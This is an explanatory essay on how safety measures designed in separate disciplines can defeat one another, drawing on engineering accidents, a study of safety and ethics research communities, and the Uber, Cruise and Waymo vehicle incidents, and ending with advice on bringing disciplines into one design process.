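# Side effects of designing AI safety in separate disciplines

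## Why safety measures from separate disciplines can collide

An AI system that works among people usually has protections from several professions, and each protection can do its own job well and still weaken another. Engineers fit emergency stops and alarms, lawyers write requirements for consent and record-keeping, ethicists write rules about dignity and privacy, and social scientists advise on how staff will use the system.

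In a hypothetical hospital, a mobile robot patrols a ward at night, using software that checks its camera picture for anything resembling a fall. When the software detects a possible fall, the robot halts and sends live video to an operator in another building, who decides whether to call a nurse. The hospital's privacy officers reasonably do not want strangers watching patients in their nightclothes, so they commission a filter that removes every human figure from the video before it leaves the robot. If a patient then slips down between the bed and the wall, the robot halts and sends the video, but the operator sees an empty floor and may not call a nurse.

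Neither the filter nor the alarm malfunctioned. The privacy officers had tested the filter and found that viewers could not recognise patients. The engineers had tested the alarm with unfiltered video, and the operators spotted the falls, but nobody had tested the filter and the alarm together.

The robot, operator, nurses, night routine and privacy policy form a socio-technical system, which is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in use. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, whether a device, an algorithm, a procedure, an ethical rule or a legal duty, so the filter and the operator are both safeguards. A side effect is a harm or loss of protection that a safeguard causes outside its own purpose and that its designers did not intend. A trade-off is a loss that people knowingly accept for a gain.

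A loss is a trade-off, rather than a side effect, if people knew about it and accepted it. If the hospital had known that the filter would stop the operator from seeing, and had decided that privacy was worth a slower response, the picture would have been just as empty, but the hospital would have made a trade-off. Patients could then object to the decision and managers could revisit it, which they can't do when nobody has noticed the loss.

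Interactions between safeguards are well documented, but the claim that separation between disciplines causes the harm needs its own evidence in each case. The hospital's accident may have resulted from a disciplinary silo, meaning a professional community that defines and solves a problem with little exchange with the others working on it. But it could also have happened if a single engineer had written both the filter and the alarm and forgotten one while working on the other.

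### Four meanings of "safe"

Nancy Leveson's safety engineering textbook, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives the engineer's definition of safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an event involving "an unplanned and ...". Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe. The definition leaves open which losses are unacceptable. Somebody has to decide that, and engineering has no special method for doing so.

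Engineers also tend to simplify human behaviour in their models. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, describe how researchers working on robots and other autonomous machines typically model a person as a disturbance to a dynamical system. The researchers predict what the person will probably do, then prove that the machine stays safe if the person's behaviour falls within some margin of that prediction. This is sensible for a car changing lanes, but it will not reveal why workers on a night shift have started ignoring an alarm.

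A social scientist would start with the organisation that runs the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) applies decades of research on disasters to AI, and one of its cases is the space shuttle Challenger. The physical cause was a rubber seal that failed in the cold, but some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the loss to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gets used to a warning sign because nothing has gone wrong yet. On this view, safety depends on workload, incentives, and whether staff can report bad news to their superiors. Kroll and colleagues concede that organisational measures can improve safety but never guarantee it. The approach also tends to leave out the numerical limits an engineer has to build to, such as a distance, a speed or a time in seconds.

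Ethicists ask whose safety is at stake and who decided that. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that "safe" is a vague word in AI because people apply it variously to a technical design criterion, the conditions of operation, or the experience of users, and these may not agree. More mathematics will not always settle the question. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter to a comparable degree but no common scale ranks them. A patient's privacy and a patient's quick rescue seem to be such a pair. The paper proposes deliberation with the people affected, including channels for dissent. Engineers often object that the results are hard to turn into a working system. The objection has some merit, because deliberation can take a month and a robot may need a rule the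 same night.

Procedure matters a great deal to lawyers. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) illustrates this with American discrimination law. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may generally fire the same person for another reason, though the outcome is identical. Programmers like to encode the 80% guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices hiring, as a fairness threshold. In court, failing to meet that guideline only begins the argument. The employer can reply that the test was job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can answer that the employer refused to use an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. The paper is about fairness, so applying it to physical safety is an extrapolation, but lawyers probably approach safety in a similar way, by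 asking who owed a duty and whether they took the proper steps. This approach tends to leave out harm that happens after everyone has taken those steps, as when the hospital has a lawful privacy policy and a signed consent form but the patient is lying on the floor.

These are professional habits and plenty of individuals escape them. Leveson, an engineer, writes at length about organisations.

### Why working parts can make an unsafe whole

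Engineers have long handled complicated machines by taking them apart, analysing each part, and combining the results. They can find the weight of an aircraft, for example, by adding up the weights of its parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, lists the conditions for this to work. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, with no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be enough to examine their interactions two at a time. Weight meets these conditions, and the safety of older electromechanical equipment met them closely enough. The conditions no longer hold when a system includes software and human operators. Safety then becomes what systems theorists call an emergent property, which arises from how the parts interact and cannot be determined by examining each part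 separately.

One account of the Mars Polar Lander failure shows how safety measures from separate disciplines can collide. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which the software had to cut immediately on landing to avoid damage. Very sensitive sensors in the legs signalled contact with the ground. They were also expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded during descent, but the software requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. However, the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. When the legs unfolded, the sensors gave a false signal and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

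After most of their cases, Leveson and Thomas ask the reader which component failed, and the expected answer is "none". Every part would have passed a test against its own specification, because the error lay in what the specifications left out about each other. An incomplete requirement is surely a kind of failure too, and Leveson and Thomas do not really dispute this, since they blame flaws in the system engineering process.

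Decisions made by different people can interact in the same way as sensors and engines. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The company had moved the ship to a route whose berth did not suit it, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow to the ramp. To keep to the schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before anyone had shut the bow doors. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to shut them, was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck ran the length of the ship without dividers to make loading easier, so water that came in could slide to one side as the ship turned. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed the same route with its bow doors open and arrived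 without incident.

In Leveson's reading, the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but did not see how those decisions affected the others. This is close to the silo claim, but these groups were departments and firms in the shipping business, not academic disciplines, and a door light would have helped whether or not they talked to each other.

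Kroll and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A benchmark score for fairness, robustness or alignment describes a model, which is one component of a system. They say such scores are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, even when the model is so large that it seems to be the entire system. For example, the hospital's fall detector could score perfectly on every test set without making the patient any better off.

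### From Merton to the ripple effect

The idea that well-meant action can go wrong is much older than computing. The sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* is a classic statement of it. Merton noted that some unanticipated consequences are welcome, though "side effect", as defined above, covers only the unwelcome ones. He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. They lack knowledge. They make errors, often by repeating what worked last time. They want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else might follow. They hold values that require the act regardless of its consequences. And a public prediction can itself change what people do, so that it no longer comes true.

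Getting professions to talk to each other should help with collisions caused by missing knowledge and with some of those caused by errors. It would help less when a privacy officer understands the operator's problem but still believes that filming undressed patients is wrong, or when a manager needs the robot working by Monday.

Selbst and colleagues brought this line of thought into machine learning by describing five "traps" for researchers who try to make algorithms fair. The framing trap is modeling only part of the system over which fairness has to hold. The portability trap is moving a tool from the social setting it suits to another. The formalism trap is letting a formula stand in for a concept that people contest and settle through procedure. The solutionism trap is never asking whether the problem calls for technology at all. The ripple effect trap, which is the closest to Merton,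 is failing to understand that putting a technology into an existing social system changes how people there behave and what they value.

The running example is the risk score, a number that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend. A judge who receives such scores may defer to them because they look rigorous, or resist them as a private company's intrusion, and may do one in the first month and the other a year later. Defendants adapt too. One scoring system used a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how many of the person's friends had been arrested, and it is easy to see which answer helps. If the designers assumed honest answers, the score gradually stops matching what they tested. Values can shift as well, because a score used at sentencing measures dangerousness and so draws attention to one of at least seven purposes of punishment that lawyers recognise.

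Selbst and colleagues argue mostly from plausible cases and took no measurements of their own, but they do draw on fieldwork by others. The sociologist Stephen Barley watched two otherwise identical hospitals install CT scanners and found that radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. Unlike Merton, Selbst and colleagues recommend a pilot study before full deployment to see whether judges follow the scores.

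### Three routes to a collision

A safeguard can have a side effect without interacting with any other safeguard. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental firm in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries carry cars with their engines off, so the cars were disabled on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. When two safeguards are involved, they can collide in at least three ways: they issue incompatible commands, one removes information that the other needs, or one changes the behaviour that the other relies on.

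Incompatible commands are the easiest conflicts to find, because they are often visible in the written requirements. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped in line with a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Both rules are ordinary engineering requirements that protect passengers, so no gap between disciplines explains the conflict.

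Some safety measures conflict only in certain weather. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until it has evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not register the landing. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust, the software blocked it, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

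In the hospital robot example, one safety measure removes information that another needs. This kind of collision is harder to spot because the requirements, "hide the patient's body" and "call the operator after a fall", don't contradict each other. A real case occurred in 1994, when American forces shot down two US Army helicopters in the no-fly zone over Iraq. The official report noted that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required inside the zone. Leveson, citing an independent account, adds that the American commander had exempted them from the switch to address a different safety concern, a fact missing from the report's chain of events. The exemption left the helicopters off the channel that the zone's procedure relied on.

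A safety measure can lose the power it needs, just as it can lose information. In a 2013 aircraft incident that Leveson and Thomas discuss, a ventilation system should have opened valves to carry battery smoke out of the aircraft. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that supplied the ventilation system with electricity, so the valves did not open.

One safeguard can undermine another through its effect on people's behaviour. Selbst and colleagues imagine a vendor who guarantees that a risk score, with set thresholds for low, medium and high risk, will keep racial disparity below a certain percentage. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. A judge who follows it only some of the time has in effect moved the thresholds, and if the departures are themselves biased, the guarantee may be worth nothing. Yet the judge's freedom to depart from the score is itself a legal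 safeguard, meant to ensure that no machine alone decides whether a person goes to jail. The two protections come from different professions, and testing the software alone would not reveal the conflict.

One accident can involve more than one route. When an airliner touched down very softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the interlock again kept the thrust reversers shut. The pilots had learned to expect the reversers to open, as they always had, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

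### How separate are the communities?

Silos may contribute to such collisions, and they exist even within AI research. Andrus and colleagues compared the histories of three subfields and found that each had grown up around a different feared outcome: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and physical accidents for research on robots and other machines that share control with people. They report that the subfields overlap in substance but seldom engage with one another. All three are mainly technical, so the distance from any of them to a hospital's legal department is presumably greater.

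Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four in machine learning, five in language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, based on their papers. They then drew a network linking co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

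In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would have been around half if the two groups had mixed at random, so the separation is large. But 51% of those 4,564 regular contributors carry the mixed label, meaning they have published in both vocabularies. The published shares (73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers, 83.1% overall) fit together exactly if every counted link joins people classed as either safety or ethics, which suggests that the calculation leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to a side.

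The other main result is that few people connect the two communities. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the detailed results give this figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, that share was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because co-author networks have hubs, and the divide between safety and ethics adds little.

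The results on distance are also mixed. In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the network is randomly labelled. But ethics authors are thinly connected to everyone, including one another, and only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close.

Sorting papers by keyword also limits what can be concluded from the numbers. "Scalable oversight" is on the safety list and "human-in-the-loop" is on the ethics list, so two papers about people supervising machines may be classified differently because they use different terms. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that a different taxonomy could give different results, and that co-authorship doesn't capture influence through reading and citation. They covered twelve conferences, none of them on robotics, and left out journals, where much of the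 work in law and sociology is published.

The study's larger limit is that it measures separation but has no data on harm. It follows people who write papers, and does not record whether any product had two safeguards that defeated each other, or whether mixed teams build fewer such products than separate ones. To show that separation caused harm, an investigator has to start from a particular failure and find out what the designers of each safeguard knew about the other.

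## Road vehicle cases in which one safeguard defeated another

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on safeguards that defeat one another, because their computers log what the sensors detect and accidents on public roads attract investigators. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco, and in 2025 Waymo robotaxis blocked streets in the same city during a power cut. Federal investigators published a detailed account of the Uber crash, but much of what outsiders know about the other two incidents comes from the companies or from people they hired.

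When a self-driving car has a fault or its software can no longer cope, the car must reach a safe state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. Arizona's governor defined the term in an executive order of March 2018, giving the example of "bringing the vehicle to a complete stop". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, quotes the order in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Federal guidance of the time, summarised in the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, asked developers to document how their cars would reach a minimal risk condition and suggested moving the vehicle to a safe position off the road right after a crash.

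Stopping at once and moving out of traffic are both sensible, but a car cannot always do both. The right choice can depend on something the car fails to detect, such as a person lying underneath it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with driving software still in development, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

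The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and recent positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It reclassified the woman repeatedly, each time treating her as a new object. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's data.

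| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification and prediction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | None |
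| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan fails; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

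The car lost a little speed before the alarm only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The one-second delay, which Uber called action suppression, was a safeguard. Software in development raises false alarms, and Uber did not want its cars making violent manoeuvres for no reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false braking, but they show that Uber's worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes unexpectedly risks being hit from behind.

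Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation requiring deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in these situations, so the design relied on the operator watching the road.

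The limit on jerk probably mattered as much as the delay. At 5 metres per second cubed, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking that Uber allowed, and this car had 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph if the software had started braking immediately within the jerk and braking limits. After the crash, Uber abolished the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With those changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low 20s mph. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased without the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

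The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber, with Volvo's cooperation, had arranged for both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for which system to obey if both sent a command. Switching off the factory system prevented these problems, but Uber's software did not fully replace it.

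Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With its factory braking active, the car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

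The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding.

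People monitor reliable machines badly, and Uber had recently removed one protection against this. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave the job to the driver, which let it put more test cars on the road. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who might have objected to her using a phone. A camera in each car recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

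The law did not prevent the problem either. No federal standard required the factory braking system, so switching it off broke no rule. Arizona required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies that kept a person in the car were exempt, and Uber, which had an operator in its car, submitted no declaration. In effect, the state and Uber's engineers were both relying on that operator.

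Anyone who compared Uber's decisions could have seen the danger. The one-second delay relied on an attentive operator, but removing the second employee made inattention more likely, and the disabled Volvo system could no longer compensate for it. Hardly anyone was responsible for making that comparison. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division or safety manager. The head of operations handled a safety manager's duties without experience in safety management.

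The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

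Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Their findings appeared in one file as two separate documents. Koopman (2024) is a reconstruction of the crash by Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University. It describes 109 pages from the lawyers, mostly about who knew what and who told whom, and 86 partly redacted pages of technical analysis.

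The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* recounts Exponent's finding that the software correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors the software made after the collision: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the robotaxi that had hit her, and misjudged the robotaxi's own position. It classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop.

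Press accounts of the investigation need some caution. Luu, a commentator who read five news stories about it and then skimmed Quinn Emanuel's report, suspected that four of the stories were written by people who had not read the report. But the accounts used here agree on the misclassification, the pull-over and the distance.

Pulling over is a sensible rule for most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had another reason to value this rule. Smart Cities Dive reports that people had complained about stranded Cruise cars since the service began in summer 2022, and had accused the cars of interfering with emergency vehicles. It is unclear whether those complaints influenced the design.

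The pull-over rule relied on the software having classified the collision correctly and on nobody being in the way. The robotaxi had already stopped, which was a safe state by Arizona's definition, but it moved again because of one wrong classification. Firefighters and paramedics could probably have spotted the weakness, since they are used to finding people under vehicles. An engineer could probably have spotted it too, by asking what the car should do if it had been tracking a pedestrian, detected an impact, and could no longer find her, a situation in which a human driver would get out and look.

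Crash reporting is a safeguard too, because regulators can only restrict a dangerous vehicle if they know what it did. After the crash, Cruise staff met with regulators and other officials and played, or tried to play, a video of the robotaxi dragging the woman. Because of transmission problems, some regulators did not see the car pull over. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise "did not verbally point out these facts" despite the problems with the video. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's early communications with some regulators mentioned only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

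The disclosure therefore depended on officials seeing the crucial seconds of a video over an unreliable connection. The Cruise staff in the meetings could have avoided this by describing in one sentence what those seconds showed.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department said it did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a later written report to the federal road safety regulator. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the vice president of communications left the company.

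Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Smith points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length in its report but does not mention GM's. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it leaves the account incomplete.

### The Waymo cars that waited for an answer

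On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights at major intersections. Torres (2025) describes social media videos of several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that it designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car may occasionally ask a person for confirmation before it proceeds. On one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived close together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets, which Waymo acknowledges made the congestion worse.

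A small increase in demand can produce a backlog like this. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. We can't tell from the figure of 7,000 crossings how long the real queue was.

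A robotaxi that has received an answer from remote assistance may still be unable to move because other robotaxis are blocking it. According to a commentary on images of such jams from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS), clearing one may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent.

Waymo introduced the confirmation check to make sure that a car took the safest action in an unclear situation, but the check relied on requests being spread out over time. They probably are in ordinary service, because one car might need help with roadworks and another, at a different time, with a parked lorry. In a power cut, many cars have the same problem at once. The four-way-stop rule was supposed to keep the cars moving through intersections where the traffic lights were out, but the check stopped some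 of them from using it.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo had adopted the check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. Like the safe voyage of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*'s sister ship, those outages were weak evidence, because they could not show what happens when staff receive more requests than they can answer. Anyone at Waymo who compared the size of the fleet with the number of people answering requests could have seen the risk. City emergency planners could have pointed out that a single fault can turn off traffic signals in several districts.

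Koopman gave Fortune (2025) a similar diagnosis the day before Waymo published its explanation. He called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and said they did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

During the blackout, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company planned a software update to help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. If the update means fewer human checks, Waymo will be accepting a little more risk at each intersection to make a jam less likely.

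Neither a rule to always stop nor a rule to always clear the road would have been right in both cases, because Cruise's robotaxi did harm by moving after it had stopped and Waymo's cars did harm by staying where they were.

### Did a silo cause these failures?

A disciplinary silo caused an accident only if people in one discipline knew something that would have changed a safeguard's design, and the designers did not know it because the two groups lacked contact. If the designers knew and went ahead anyway, cost, haste or poor judgement is a more likely explanation. If nobody knew, or somebody made a mistake, more contact might not have helped. The evidence has to show what people knew before the accident, since almost any gap looks obvious afterwards.

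None of these cases clearly passes the test, though Tempe comes closest. Psychologists had published evidence since at least the early 1980s that people are poor at noticing the failures of a machine that rarely fails. Uber's emergency design depended on the operator noticing such failures. An engineer who did not know this research could easily have treated the operator as a reliable backup.

However, Uber was partly aware of the problem. It required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, partly to keep them vigilant, and it had already caught some of them using phones. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk, not that it was unaware of it. The NTSB's findings do not establish whether the engineers who designed the one-second delay knew how operators behaved in the cars. A memo or the minutes of a design meeting might show whether they did.

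Uber's training and software teams also treated jaywalkers differently. Trainers taught operators to expect them and rehearsed the situation with motorised dummies. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The programmers presumably knew about jaywalkers, so the software was probably unfinished and the company probably expected operators to make up for it.

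Engineers at Volvo and Uber both knew about the conflict and agreed on how to avoid it, so separation doesn't explain the disabled factory brakes. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority. Both systems could therefore have run together before the crash if Uber had been willing to spend the time and money, although the NTSB attributes the original decision to technical complexity and gives no cost. Uber's motive for removing the second employee was clearer, since it said this allowed more cars on the road.

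In most of these decisions, Uber traded some protection for smoother driving, a simpler design or faster testing. There is no sign that anyone at Uber assessed or accepted the combined loss, and in that respect it was a side effect. Uber's remedy fits this reading. It created a separate safety department under people with long experience of safety management and, according to the NTSB, formed a team to improve the link between development and testing.

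The dragging in San Francisco looks more like a simple error. The software misjudged the collision, and the pull-over rule had no adequate check against that mistake. Exponent's reported findings do not identify a group that understood the danger but was not heard. It would help to know whether anyone with experience rescuing people from road accidents had reviewed the rule.

It is harder to tell why Cruise did not mention the dragging to regulators, even though it had the video. A silo would explain the omission if the engineers had understood the dragging and the people briefing regulators had not. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if staff knew about the dragging and either thought the video was enough or used poor judgement.

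Waymo's stoppages seem to have happened because its fleet outgrew a precaution from its early days. The company comes close to admitting this when it says it is now adjusting the confirmation checks to suit its current scale. The engineers who wrote the check and the managers who staffed the response team probably didn't coordinate well enough, even though they worked at the same company on closely related tasks. Outsiders can't tell from Waymo's explanation whether an engineer had warned about a citywide outage, or whether managers had considered hiring more staff and decided it would cost too much.

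## Bringing engineers, social scientists, ethicists and lawyers into one design process

Uber's test programme had several safeguards, but hardly anyone had the job of comparing them. To avoid this, a developer has to decide who should compare the safeguards, when they should do it, and whether they will have the authority to change anything.

Practical advice on bringing these disciplines together was hard to find a few years ago. In *Building Resilient Governance Frameworks for Human-Robot Collaboration*, López Cañellas, Kerr and Vaughan (2023) reviewed 40 articles, selected from 2,753, on the policy and ethics of AI in workplaces where people and robots work together. They found many calls for disciplines to cooperate, but reported that detailed guidelines on how to do it "remain scarce". The two-page review does not explain why they chose those 40 articles, so the finding is closer to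 an informed impression than a count. Researchers have since published more detailed guidance, including some from healthcare projects in Munich and from workshops at Google.

### Whom to involve, and when

A design team needs people who understand the harms its system could cause, and not all of them are engineers. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, give two examples. Car designers based seat belts and crash-test dummies on the average male body, and women died in crashes at higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, did not make sure they were accurate for darker-skinned patients, so the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels in these patients during the Covid pandemic.

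Adding a lawyer and an ethicist might not have fixed either device, because the missing knowledge was about bodies. In a hospital, nurses, porters, cleaners or patients may have that knowledge. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven health AI projects that involved ethicists and social scientists. In one, nursing students with no experience of robots suggested care robot setups that the researchers had not thought of.

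Willem and colleagues divide a project into three stages. During planning, the ethicist or social scientist works out who has a stake in the project and agrees with the engineers on what their own role will be. During development, they watch how the team makes decisions and report problems while the team can still change the project. At the end, they check how the team handled those problems and make sure it reports any that remain.

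The group should also meet whenever someone wants to change a safeguard or the conditions it depends on. Uber removed the second employee from its cars after testing had begun, and Waymo's fleet outgrew a check that had worked for a smaller fleet. Even a good planning discussion would probably have missed both changes.

### Four ways to organise the work

A review at the end takes the least effort, because the reviewers need only a few days and the engineers can work uninterrupted until then. It can catch faults in the finished product or its paperwork, such as a missing consent form, and reviewers who took no part in the design have no reason to defend it. But changes are hardest to make at that stage, and the reviewers may ask for some that the engineers cannot make.

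A clumsy ethics review can have the side effect of making engineers less willing to listen to the next ethicist. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 ethics workshops that their team ran at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants from product and research teams. The facilitators reported that participants who saw ethics as an obstacle had often just been through mandatory ethics training or an ethics review that disappointed them or gave recommendations that were impossible to apply.

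Criticism from outside the project has a similar weakness. Dobrosovestnova, de Pagter and Weiss (2023), in *Borrowing, Poking and Entangling*, call such criticism "poking". One of their examples is the argument, based on an analysis of 96 papers on human-robot interaction, that researchers portray older people as weak and burdensome. A robot designer could learn from that, but editors and reviewers in the field tend to find such work too general or too critical to act on. It usually appears in other venues, where designers may never read it.

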